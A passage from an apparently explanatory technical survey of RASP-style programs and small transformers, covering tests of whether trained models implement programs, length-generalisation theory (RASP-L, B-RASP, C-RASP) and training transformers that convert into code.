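| Task | Layers, heads | Best model | Average | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
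|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.99 | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Histogram, with BOS | 1, 1 | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| Histogram, without BOS | 1, 2 | 99.97 | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.58 | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.96 | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Most frequent | 3, 2 | 95.99 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| One bracket type | 2, 1 | 99.67 | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
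| Two bracket types | 3, 1 | 99.85 | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

At the predicted size, the best model scored above 99.5% on every task except "most frequent". The predicted size for two bracket types assumes `select_best`, an operation that RASP doesn't have, which keeps only the highest-scoring marked position. In plain RASP, the program needs four layers and two heads.

Per-token accuracy looks better than per-string accuracy would. A network that ran the program exactly would make no errors, but the double-histogram model, at 99.58% per-token accuracy, gets about one token in 240 wrong. If its errors were independent, about a fifth of 50-token strings would contain at least one.

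Most of the smaller models did worse. Accuracy on reversing fell from 99.9% to 23.1% with one layer, where guessing would score about 1%. Part of the drop may come from having fewer heads in total, so Weiss and colleagues also trained models with one layer fewer but twice as many heads per layer. They doubled the embedding size too, so that each head kept its width. This raised accuracy on the double histogram from 40.5% to 83.5%, so the missing layer doesn't explain the whole drop.

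A smaller model may also fail because training didn't find a solution that exists. In the double histogram task, a single head that attends equally to all positions can compute the share of positions held by each of the 26 letters and by the BOS token. Dividing each letter's share by the BOS token's share gives all 26 counts, and a wide enough feed-forward layer could compute the answer from them. One layer with one head is enough in principle, but the trained one-layer models didn't come close to solving the task.

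### Why sorting needs only one layer

Sorting was the main exception. One-layer models averaged 99.0%, and those with two heads averaged 99.9%, slightly better than the two-layer models. Weiss and colleagues found that the one-layer models' attention was fairly uniform. They concluded that these models had learned to count how often each token occurs, as counting sort does.

The RASP program can sort sequences from an alphabet of any size, but training used only 100 different tokens, which made the counting method possible. The two-layer models had enough capacity for either method, and both methods give the same outputs, so accuracy doesn't show which one the models used. Retraining with a much larger alphabet might show this, because a counting model has to keep track of every possible token.

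### Testing lengths outside the training range

A RASP program is a rule for inputs of any length, so testing a model on lengths not seen in training can reveal that it learned something narrower. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, did this for three operations on strings of a's and b's: copying, reversing and "flip" (changing every a to b and every b to a). They trained small models on 28,000 examples of either 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 characters, then tested them on shorter and longer strings.

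| Operation | Training lengths | Shorter strings | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, flip | correct | mostly correct | correct beginning, but the model stops too early |
| Reverse | correct or nearly so | wrong | wrong from the beginning |

The error rate rose to nearly 100% as soon as the strings were longer than the training limit. With copying and flipping, however, most of the letters the models produced were correct. These models produce their answer one letter at a time and must also predict when to stop, which a RASP program doesn't need to do because its output always has the same length as its input. The models may therefore have learned the program's rule for the letters but a separate, wrong rule for stopping. Zavoral and colleagues suggest blocking the end-of-sequence token to see whether the models would continue correctly, but they did not try this.

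A variant of the experiment shows how strongly the models depended on familiar lengths. Filler symbols extended every answer to a total length of 70, so training answers of 31 to 40 letters had only 30 to 39 filler symbols. A 10-letter answer needs 60, and the models often stopped before reaching the full length. These early stops became more common later in training.

The failure on shorter strings is stronger evidence against the reversing program. All positions in a 15-letter string also occurred in training, so subtracting the index from the length should work there. These models apparently learned a method specific to the lengths they had seen.

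The reversing models had one layer, whereas the RASP program has two. Zavoral and colleagues treat two layers as a minimum, but the program only shows that two are enough. The architectures also differ. A sequence-to-sequence transformer has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, so even with one layer in each, it performs several attention steps in a row. So the result doesn't conflict with the one-layer failure in the earlier experiments.

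### Comparing attention patterns

Weiss and colleagues also compared the trained models' attention with the programs' selectors, by eye and without a numerical measure of similarity. They counted only the histogram with a BOS token as a full match. On the input "aabbaabb", each position attended to the BOS token and to all copies of its own letter, as in the program.

The trained model only partly matched the program for reversing a sequence. The second head attended to the mirror-image position, as the program's `flip` selector does. The first head should have attended equally to all positions to compute the length, but it attended more to the last one. The last position's index is one less than the length, so this head may have computed the length differently. Softmax attention can pick out the highest index if the scores rise steeply with position. The program would then describe the second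 step correctly but not how the model computes the length.

A full match between attention patterns is still weak evidence, because the patterns show which positions a head attends to but not what information it copies from them or how later layers use it. A head that attends equally to all positions could be computing the length, the share of "x" tokens or the counts for sorting, because in RASP these computations use the same selector with different values.

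Even the histogram program's attention pattern fits more than one program. When a position attends equally to the BOS token and to w copies of its letter, the histogram program calculates w from the BOS token's share of the attention, 1/(1 + w). Another program could calculate w from the letters' combined share, w/(1 + w). Both programs have the same attention pattern and the same output on every input.

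A head can also have the right attention pattern without affecting the answer. Its value matrix may carry nothing useful, or later layers may not use its output.

### Training a model to imitate a program

A program may fit into a transformer even if ordinary training doesn't find it. To test this, Weiss and colleagues trained three further models to reproduce their programs' attention patterns. They added the squared difference between the model's attention and the program's to the loss, multiplied by 100 because it was otherwise very small.

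| Task | Best accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with attention supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 99.58% | 99.9% |
| Sort | 99.96% | 99.0% |
| Most frequent | 95.99% | 99.9% |

The supervised models' attention looked similar to the programs' selectors. For "most frequent", supervision also seems to have led to a better solution than ordinary training did, though the comparison isn't exact. The supervised models trained for 250 epochs instead of 100, although they reached high accuracy much earlier. The supervised sorting model used an alphabet of 52 tokens instead of 100.

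These results show that a transformer can learn to solve the tasks while using the programs' attention patterns. They don't show that a model trained only on correct answers would learn the same method. Because the loss directly rewarded matching the patterns, a match is weaker evidence that the model runs the program than it would be without attention supervision. In the "most frequent" model, Weiss and colleagues supervised only one of the two heads in each of the second and third layers, so the other heads could have done part of the computation differently.

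### Swapping activations

Interchange interventions test what a component carries. In the reversing program, the first head supplies only the length, and this gives two predictions for a model that is reversing "abc". The researcher inserts the first head's activations from another string:

| Source of the activations | Length they carry | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| no swap | 3 | c, b, a |
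| "xyz" | 3 | c, b, a |
| "wxyz" | 4 | unpredictable, c, b |

The first swap should change nothing, because both strings have three letters. After the second, each position attends one place too far to the right. Position 0 has no position 3 to attend to, while position 1 copies the "c" and position 2 copies the "b". A head that carried letters as well as the length would probably fail the first test, and one that didn't carry the length would fail the second. A researcher would repeat the swaps on many pairs of strings and count how often the predictions are right.

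This test would suit the trained reversing model, whose first head had the wrong attention pattern. If the model passed, the head would carry the length, however it computed it. Replacing the value at the last position with one from the middle could then show whether the model reads the length from the last position's index. If it does, the replacement would change the answer. The same replacement has no effect in the RASP program, where the value is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. Weiss and colleagues did not run such interventions.

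Sun and Toneva point out that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient to show that a transformer runs a given program. For example, the swaps cannot distinguish the two histogram programs, because both heads encode w, one as 1/(1 + w) and the other as w/(1 + w), and swapping either has the same effect on the output.

The result also depends on how researchers match the network's activations with the program's variables. Sun and Toneva cite work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) showing that, under mild assumptions, practically any network with the right outputs counts as running the algorithm if any matching is allowed, however complicated. A convincing test therefore fixes a simple matching in advance, such as one attention head per variable.

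### Replacing a part with code

The last test replaces part of the network with the corresponding part of the program and checks whether the network still works. In the reversing model, the researcher could replace the second head's learned attention pattern with the `flip` matrix computed from the program, leaving the values that the head carries over unchanged.

The first head is harder to replace, because code that returns the number 3 doesn't show how the network stores that number. The researcher could record the head's output on many strings and average it for each combination of length and position. The resulting lookup table would then supply the head's output for new strings from length and position alone. If accuracy stays high, the later layers need nothing else from the head.

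Replacing part of the network with code is a more demanding test than a swap, because the code has to supply everything that the rest of the network uses. In a swap, the inserted activation comes from the network itself and includes anything else the head computes. But the replacement test covers only the replaced part, and accuracy might stay high because another component compensates. Replacing several parts at once reduces this risk.

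Weiss and colleagues did not include such replacements in their experiments. In their parity experiments, Shaw and colleagues trained the feed-forward layer to fit the compiled attention, so the results don't show whether an independently trained transformer would still work after such a replacement.

### Comparing two networks without naming the program

All five tests need a program to start with. Sun and Toneva instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying that interpretation. An interpretation is a description of the algorithm at a chosen level of detail. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

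Nobody can check all such networks, so their method, Congruity, uses a sample:

1. For each of the two networks, make a variant by changing components that don't affect the behaviour being studied.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Score 1 if the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, and 0 otherwise. Then do the same for the second network.
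4. Repeat for n rounds and add up the scores to get s.

$$\mathrm{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, so s is about n and the result is close to 1. If the variant is always closer, s is 2n and the result is 0. Sun and Toneva tested networks trained to follow RASP programs and found an average of 0.43 between different sorting programs, which means that a network with the same program was closer in roughly 79% of comparisons.

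The formula has a weakness because it adds the two directions together. Suppose the first network's variants are all very similar to it, while the second network is less similar to its own variants than to the first network. One comparison then always scores 1 and the other always scores 0, so the total is n and Congruity is 1, even though the networks are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal this.

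Sun and Toneva also applied the method to pretrained language models on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium, and a different one in Pythia, another family of language models. With ten variants of each model and 200 sentences, average Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to understand how the 2.8-billion-parameter one does this task.

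With only two families, it is hard to know what caused the difference. Models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Two pairs from different families, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, were more similar than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. The published circuits also determine which components the method can change, and Gupta and colleagues' swaps in GPT-2 small suggest that some components outside the circuit affect the answer.

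In a third experiment, they compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies a word's part of speech. Average Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and quotation marks and for punctuation that ends a sentence, but not for articles and prepositions. This pattern fits their expectation that closing a bracket or ending a sentence depends mostly on grammar, while choosing a preposition depends more on meaning. The scores don't identify the algorithm the two tasks share, if there is one.

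The mathematical part of the paper explains when similar activations are good evidence. Let D be the distance between two interpretations, measured between the sets of networks that implement them, and let d be the distance between the two networks' activations. In simplified form, and under several assumptions about how activations reflect circuits, the bounds are

$$\frac{d - e_1}{1 + \lambda} \;\le\; D \;\le\; d + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + e_2$$

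Here e₁ and e₂ are allowances for error, and λ limits how much a small change in a circuit can change its activations. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much networks with the same interpretation can differ. Very different activations imply different interpretations, but similar activations imply similar interpretations only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small. Very different networks can fit a vague interpretation such as "sorts the list", so similar activations are weak evidence about whether two such interpretations are equivalent.

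A researcher could also use congruity to test a RASP program against an ordinary trained model. They would train several networks to follow the program, as was done for InterpBench, and compare them with the model. To make variants of the model, however, they would first have to know which of its components don't matter for the task.

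## Using programs to predict what transformers learn

All the tests so far start from a trained network. Programs may also help predict, before training, which tasks a transformer will learn to solve in general. Researchers usually measure this by length generalisation, or correct performance on inputs longer than those in training. Zavoral and colleagues' reversing models failed this test.

### Why the original RASP is too permissive

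In RASP, parity (whether the input contains an odd number of 1s) takes two lines:

```
ones   = length * aggregate(select_all, indicator(tokens == 1));
parity = ones % 2;
```

By this measure, parity is about as simple as reversing a string, but transformers trained on parity fail on longer inputs. The mismatch arises because an elementwise operation in RASP can be any function, including one that computes the remainder of an arbitrarily large number. A network has to learn that function from examples, which never contain counts larger than the length of the longest training input.

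A second problem Zhou and colleagues point out is that RASP allows any arithmetic on positions, such as `length - indices - 1` in the reversing program. Position vectors that support this subtraction for 20 tokens may not support it for 50, so one RASP program may need different weights for each input length.

### RASP-L: small numbers and simple positions

To avoid both problems, Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L ("learnable RASP"). It changes RASP as follows:

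- Every value except a position is a whole number from −128 to 127.
- Programs can compare positions and move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic with them.
- The same limits apply to `selector_width`, because counting a selector that marks everything would give the positions back as ordinary numbers.
- Attention is causal, and the value at the last position is the next token that the model writes.
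- `aggregate` can return the largest or smallest marked value as well as the average.

Sorting distinct numbers then needs only one attention operation:

```
greater = select(tokens, tokens, >);
next    = aggregate(greater, tokens, reduction = "min");
```

Suppose the input is 4, 12, 3, 7 and then an end marker whose code is lower than any number. The smallest value greater than the marker is 3, so the model writes 3. On the next run, the current token is 3 and the smallest value greater than it is 4, so the model writes 4. The program doesn't have to calculate where each number belongs, because the model writes the numbers one at a time.

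### B-RASP: true-or-false values and hard attention

In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) describe B-RASP, a language in which every value is true or false. An attention operation in B-RASP finds the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition and reads a value there. This corresponds to hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on one position.

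The following program accepts strings that repeat "ab", such as "abab":

```
prev_a(i) = a(j) at the rightmost j < i, otherwise false
wrong(i)  = (a(i) and prev_a(i)) or (b(i) and not prev_a(i))
accept(i) = false at the rightmost j where wrong(j), otherwise b(i)
```

On "abba", `wrong` is true at the second "b" because no "a" comes directly before it. `accept` is therefore false at the last position, which holds the program's answer, so the program rejects the string. On "abab", `wrong` is false at every position and the last letter is "b", so the program accepts.

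In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings. Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that transformers with hard attention, masking and no position information recognise exactly the star-free languages, which can be built from single letters by joining strings, combining sets and taking complements, without an operator for repetition. The strings that repeat "ab" form a star-free language because they can be defined as the strings that don't start with "b", end with "a", or contain "aa" or "bb". The strings that consist of an even number of a's do not form a star-free language, so these transformers can't recognise it, although an automaton with two states can.

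The proof translates B-RASP programs into transformers and transformers into B-RASP programs. Attention heads can carry out B-RASP's searches, and feed-forward layers can combine the results. For the reverse translation, a hard-attention head copies from a single position, so each layer can produce only finitely many different vectors, and true-or-false variables can record which vector each position contains. B-RASP is equivalent in power to linear temporal logic, a logic of "since" and "until", and logicians already knew that this logic defines the star-free languages.

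The result depends on details of the architecture. The mask has to stop each position from attending to itself. Otherwise the transformer can't tell "ab" from "aab", so it can't recognise the language of repeated "ab". Adding suitable sine and cosine position vectors lets it recognise strings consisting of an even number of a's, but not parity.

### C-RASP: counting

Real attention can average over many positions, which hard attention can't. A single averaging head can tell whether a string contains more a's than b's, and no B-RASP program can. C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, has counting as its basic operation. This program checks whether brackets balance:

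```
open(i)   = number of j <= i with "("
close(i)  = number of j <= i with ")"
bad(i)    = open(i) < close(i)
n_bad(i)  = number of j <= i with bad(j)
accept(i) = open(i) == close(i) and n_bad(i) == 0
```

On "())(", the counts are equal at the end, but `bad` is true at the third position, so the program rejects the string. C-RASP can add, subtract and compare counts, but it has no remainder operation, so the short parity program above can't be written in it.

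According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026), C-RASP can express exactly what softmax transformers can when the transformers round to a fixed number of bits outside attention and the precision inside attention grows with the logarithm of the input length. If attention also has fixed precision, the transformers match only a smaller "positive" fragment of C-RASP. A head with fixed precision can't distinguish a share of one half from a slightly larger one on a very long input, so it can't decide which letter is more common.

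### The conjecture and its conditions

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained until it fits its data is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. **Realisability.** One causal transformer can produce the correct next token for inputs of every length.
2. **Simplicity.** A short RASP-L program can do the same.
3. **Diversity.** No shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but gives wrong answers outside it.

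The conjecture is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program.

They trained small decoder-only transformers with learned position vectors, usually 20 per setting. An output counted as correct only if every token was right.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
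|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | near-perfect up to length 150 after training on lengths up to 60 |
| Find the most common token (the mode) | yes | median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training on lengths up to 10 |
| Sort distinct numbers | yes | strong at length 50 after training on lengths up to 35 |
| Copy distinct tokens | yes | perfect at length 50 after training on lengths up to 40 |
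| Copy a string of two repeating tokens | no | fails |
| Addition | no | no better than chance from 5 tokens beyond the training length |
| Parity | no | no better than chance from 5 tokens beyond the training length |

The two copying tasks differ in how the model finds the next token. If all tokens are distinct, it can find the earlier occurrence of the token it has just written and copy the token that followed. If tokens repeat, there are many earlier occurrences, and the model has to do arithmetic on positions to find the right one.

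For counting, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned the rule itself by giving them random number sequences in place of correct ones. The models almost always wrote the starting number first and then added 1 to the previous number, as the program does. They erred mostly by stopping at the wrong time.

Researchers already knew that addition and parity were hard, so the conjecture predicts little by classifying them as hard. Zhou and colleagues' use of it to redesign both tasks is more informative.

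For addition, the researchers put a label, called an index hint, before each digit, with the same label for digits in the same place. The sum 54 + 37 becomes "a5b4 + a3b7", and the model writes the answer in reverse order as "b1a9". The labels let the model find matching digits by lookup, and the reversed order means it has already worked out the previous digit's result when it needs the carry. For parity, they added a scratchpad, which is text the model writes before its answer. The scratchpad lists the label of each 1 and the parity so far, so each step depends only on the one before it.

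| Format | Result at length 50 |
|---|---|
| Addition with hints, usual order, random numbers | generalises |
| Addition with hints, usual order, long chains of carries | fails |
| The same, after training on carry chains of all lengths | generalises |
| Addition with hints, reversed answer, long chains of carries | most runs perfect after training on more than 40 digits |
| Parity, scratchpad with running parity | some runs perfect after training on lengths up to 30, all after 40 |
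| Parity, scratchpad with the last digit of the sum | no significant generalisation |
| Mode, with a scratchpad | worse than without one |

The result for the mode task is evidence against the simpler explanation that writing out intermediate steps always helps. The scratchpad for this task looks natural to a person, but producing it requires a longer RASP-L program than producing the answer alone.

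A further experiment compared RASP-L with polynomial degree as a measure of simplicity. The model had to decide whether 20 bits were all 1, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. It was right on every test input, including those with a 0 among the last five. The RASP-L program for the task takes one line and looks for a 0 anywhere, and ignoring the last five bits would make it longer. A competing theory, that transformers learn the polynomial of lowest degree that fits the data, predicts that the model would ignore those bits.

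### A proof for idealised training

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task has no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with an extended version of C-RASP that adds periodic position tests ("is this position even?") and local ones ("is this the previous position?").

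They also replace gradient descent with an ideal learner. For each context length n, the learner considers every transformer that matches the target function f on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. From this set, U_n, it chooses a transformer T_n that satisfies

$$R(T_n) \le \frac{1}{n} + \inf_{T \in U_n} R(T)$$

The penalty R adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the attention between distant positions. The learner therefore picks almost the simplest transformer that fits all the short inputs perfectly.

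The main theorem is about Limit Transformers, mathematical objects with unlimited context that use positions only in periodic and local ways. If a Limit Transformer can compute f, the penalty stays bounded as n grows, and from some length N₀ onwards every chosen transformer is correct on its whole context. The converse also holds. The proof works because a bounded penalty leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so only correct ones remain beyond the longest of these lengths. The guarantee covers every program in the extended C-RASP, because each has a Limit Transformer.

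Huang, Yang and colleagues show that no Limit Transformer can solve some tasks by imagining an input of 2N tokens split between two people. For a Limit Transformer, the person with the first half needs to send only about log N bits for the other to compute everything in the second half. Copying an arbitrary string would require sending about N bits, so no Limit Transformer can do it. They rule out addition the same way.

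For these tasks, the penalty must grow without limit as inputs get longer. This doesn't strictly rule out generalisation from length n/2 to length n, so the prediction of failure is less certain than the guarantee of success.

Huang, Yang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages (those that a finite automaton can recognise), with inputs of up to 50 tokens. They chose each model's settings by its performance on lengths up to 100, so only the results on lengths 101 to 150 are a fair test. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none, and the models generalised only on those 13. Predicting success for every language would have been right for 13 of the 17, so the four failures are the most informative results. Success and failure on the algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions.

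Some of the languages also separate C-RASP from B-RASP:

| Strings accepted | B-RASP, no positions | C-RASP, no positions | C-RASP, periodic and local positions | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more a's than b's | no | yes | yes | generalise |
| only a's, an even number of them | no | no | yes | generalise with position vectors |
| last letter other than "e" is "b" | yes | no | no | fail |
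| a's and b's, an even number of a's (parity) | no | no | no | fail |

The third language is a simple memory task, in which "a" and "b" each store a value and "e" leaves it unchanged. A hard-attention head finds the last stored value in one step, but a softmax head has to give that position almost all of its attention, no matter how many other positions there are. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) calls the resulting errors on flip-flop, a similar task, "persistent glitches". C-RASP therefore predicts training results better here, though Yang, Chiang and Angluin set out to describe what hard-attention transformers can represent, not what ordinary ones learn.

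### How long do the training inputs have to be?

The theorem guarantees that a sufficient length N₀ exists but doesn't give its size. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved the first bounds for limit transformers. With one layer and finite precision, two models that differ by at most ε on all inputs up to length N differ by at most a constant times ε on every input, for some N that is at most of the order of the larger of these two terms:

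$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta^7\,|\Sigma|^6 \left(\frac{L\,\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between different attention scores, L the size of the weights, Δ the period of the position vectors, |Σ| the number of different tokens, and τ the reach of local attention. If one model is the target and the other is the trained network, N is a sufficient training length. For any long input, the proof constructs a short one with nearly the same proportions of tokens, so each model behaves almost the same on both inputs.

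When the second term is larger, doubling the period raises the bound 128-fold. The bound is an upper limit, and real models may need far less. In tests on one-layer models, the error levelled off as test inputs grew. It levelled off at a lower value after training on longer inputs, and at a higher value for tasks with a longer period. These tests support the direction of the effects but not the exponents.

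Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that no such formula exists for C-RASP in general. If one could calculate a sufficient length from the size of a program, one could decide whether two programs are equivalent by comparing them on every string up to that length. But one can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve a given polynomial equation, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. No formula exists even for programs with just two levels of counting, as in `n_bad` above.

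This result concerns the worst program of a given size, and many ordinary tasks are much easier. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a bound for deciding whether a's outnumber b's with one level of counting, which grows only with the square of the largest constant in the program. They prove that for fixed-precision transformers, a length exponential in the program's size is always enough and sometimes necessary. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a polynomial bound by measuring the length of strings after compressing their repetitions.

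Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, drop the assumption that the learner sees every short input. Their learner draws random weights until it finds some that fit N random training strings of up to K letters. For fixed-precision transformers without position vectors, the error on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

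$$\frac{\rho B_\delta}{N\, a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\left(\mathrm{Bin}(K, \tfrac{1}{s}) \ge C\right)$$

B_δ grows with the size of the models, s is the number of letters in the alphabet, and ρ is s/(s − 1). C is an upper limit on how long a string must be to expose any difference between the learned model and the target. The factor a_C(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. It reflects how often a random training string is long and varied enough to be informative.

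Suppose there are two letters and C is 10. Then a_C is about 0.001 for K = 10, 0.59 for K = 20 and almost 1 for K = 40. Lengthening the strings from 10 to 20 letters cuts the number of strings needed about 600-fold, but lengthening them again to 40 cuts it only by a factor of 1.7. Henry and colleagues also found in experiments that, for a fixed number of training tokens, using longer strings can be better than using more strings. The formulas for C grow exponentially with the size of the heads or of the alphabet, so they are probably too loose to use for deciding how long to make the training data.

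### Objections

A program's length depends on which operations the language includes. Parity would take one line if RASP-L had a built-in parity operation, and sorting is short only because Zhou and colleagues added minimum and maximum. They justify these additions by showing how an attention layer can carry out both operations. They also concede that several lines may fit into one layer, so the number of lines is only a rough measure of difficulty for a transformer.

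C-RASP avoids part of this objection because its predictions depend only on whether a program exists, and its operations match a defined class of transformers. But researchers still have to choose which position tests to allow, and knowing that two tasks are solvable doesn't show which is harder. The bounds on training length are a first step toward comparing their difficulty.

A short program may exist even if nobody has found it. Addition in the usual order looked impossible in RASP-L until Zhou and colleagues wrote a long program for it with index hints. The C-RASP proofs deal with this uncertainty well for particular tasks, such as parity and copying. But there is no general method for finding the shortest program, and Zhou and colleagues expect the problem to be intractable.

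The diversity condition has a similar weakness. When a model fails on a task with a short program, one can always say the training data wasn't diverse enough. Models did fail at counting when all training sequences had the same length, which fits the condition, but Zhou and colleagues admit that they can't say in advance how much diversity a task needs. An unexpected failure is therefore weaker evidence against the conjecture than an unexpected success.

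Scratchpads and index hints reverse the prediction for parity and addition because the conjecture concerns the next token, and a new format changes what the next token depends on. This may seem to make the theory too flexible, but each prediction applies to a task in a given format. The claim that "transformers can't learn parity" is therefore too broad.

Position encodings are a harder problem. Zhou and colleagues found worse generalisation across the tasks they tried when they used rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, although the RASP-L programs were the same. The theorem of Huang, Yang and colleagues covers only transformers with learned absolute position encodings or none. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, with a similar guarantee for growing vocabularies,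 but the guarantee assumes the same kinds of position information and an ideal learner. Applying any of these results to a current language model is an extrapolation.

Even a correct prediction doesn't show that the network runs the predicted program, since other algorithms could generalise equally well. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They often recovered short programs from small models when the models generalised to longer inputs, but not when the models failed to generalise.

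## Training a transformer that converts into code

The method of Friedman and colleagues avoids having to work out which program a trained network runs, because it trains a network that can run nothing else. Every component makes a few discrete choices, such as which variable to read, and gradient descent searches for choices that solve the task. (Huang and colleagues put no such limits on training and extract programs from ordinary transformers.)

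### The choices a component can make

As in Tracr, every variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, and each component adds its output as a new variable. In the basic version, every variable is categorical and has k possible values, which the model stores as one-hot vectors. The two input variables are the token and the position. With L layers of H heads, the stream ends up with (2 + LH) × k dimensions.

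A head first chooses its inputs. It has three gates, one each for the query, the key and the value, and each gate picks one of the m variables in the stream. A gate is a vector π with a single 1, and it determines the whole projection matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \pi_1 I_k \\ \vdots \\ \pi_m I_k \end{pmatrix}$$

I_k is the k-by-k identity matrix, so W copies the chosen variable and ignores the rest.

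The head also chooses which key value goes with each query value. It stores this in a predicate matrix P, which has a row for each query value, a column for each key value and exactly one 1 per row. The scores are

$$S = (xW_Q)\,P\,(xW_K)^{\top}$$

P works like the table that Tracr builds from a selector, but each row can have only one match. It can express "the key equals the query", but not "the key is less than the query", because a query of 5 would have to match 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several matches per row, the models performed about as well, but the programs were harder to understand.

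The head then uses hard attention, copying the value from a single position. If several positions match, it copies from the nearest, and if none match, it copies from the BOS token.

The full version adds two kinds of component:

- **Counting heads** add up a number from all matching positions. In the first layer this number is always 1, so the head does the same as RASP's `selector_width`.
- **Lookup-table MLPs** read two variables at the same position and output one categorical variable.

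The conversion writes an MLP as a table by listing every possible input to it, so all numbers must be bounded integers. With sequences of up to eight tokens, a first-layer count lies between 0 and 8, and a table for two such counts has 81 entries. A second-layer head can add up first-layer counts and reach 64, so a table for two of its outputs could have 4,225 entries.

At the end, a linear classifier scores each possible answer by adding up contributions from all the variables. Its weights are ordinary real numbers, so the last step of every program is a table of weights rather than a readable rule.

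### Training with choices that sharpen

Gradient descent can't adjust a choice that jumps from one option to another. During training, the model therefore keeps a score z for each option and uses a weighted mixture of the options. The weights come from a method called Gumbel-softmax:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and τ is the temperature. Over the course of training, the temperature falls geometrically from 3 to 0.01. If three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the noise, the mixture changes as follows:

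| Stage of training | Temperature | Weights of the three options |
|---|---|---|
| start | 3 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 |
| halfway | 0.17 | 0.997, 0.003, 0.000 |
| end | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |

The noise lets the model sample options other than the one with the highest score. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0 before the noise is added, the first option has the highest score afterwards 67% of the time, whatever the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all of each sample's weight on one option, but which option that is only becomes predictable when training moves the scores apart. The model uses the same method for hard attention during training.

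After training, the conversion makes the model discrete by removing the noise and taking the highest-scoring option for every choice. Each head becomes a Python function with one branch for each query value, and each MLP becomes a function that looks up its inputs. The conversion merges branches with the same result and removes branches that can never run. The program computes the same function as the discrete model, but not necessarily the same one as the mixture that training optimised.

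### A worked example

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the method with sequences of alternating letters and digits, such as "a1b2b2a". At each letter, the model must output the digit that followed the same letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For the final "a" in this example, the answer is 1.

The model has two layers with one head each and no MLPs. Its four variables are the token, the position and the outputs of the two heads. Each has 10 possible values, so the stream has 40 dimensions. Even this small model has about 2 × 10²² possible combinations of gates and predicates, too many to try one by one.

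Rewritten more compactly, the extracted code is:

```python
# the entry for position 0 has no effect and is left out
copies_from = {1: 0, 2: 1, 3: 2, 4: 3, 5: 4, 6: 5, 7: 6, 8: 7, 9: 0}

def is_source(here, there):             # used by head 1
    return there == copies_from[here]

def is_same_letter(current, copied):    # used by head 2
    wanted = current if current in {"a", "b", "c", "d"} else padding
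    return copied == wanted

match_1 = select_closest(positions, positions, is_source)
head_1  = aggregate(match_1, tokens)

match_2 = select_closest(head_1, tokens, is_same_letter)
head_2  = aggregate(match_2, tokens)
```

`select_closest` takes the keys, then the queries, then the predicate. Head 1 copies the token from the previous position, so each digit's position then also contains the letter before it. Head 2 takes the current letter, finds an earlier position where head 1 wrote the same letter, and copies the digit from that position. A causal mask hides the current and later positions from both heads.

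| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | bos | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| head 1 output | bos | bos | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
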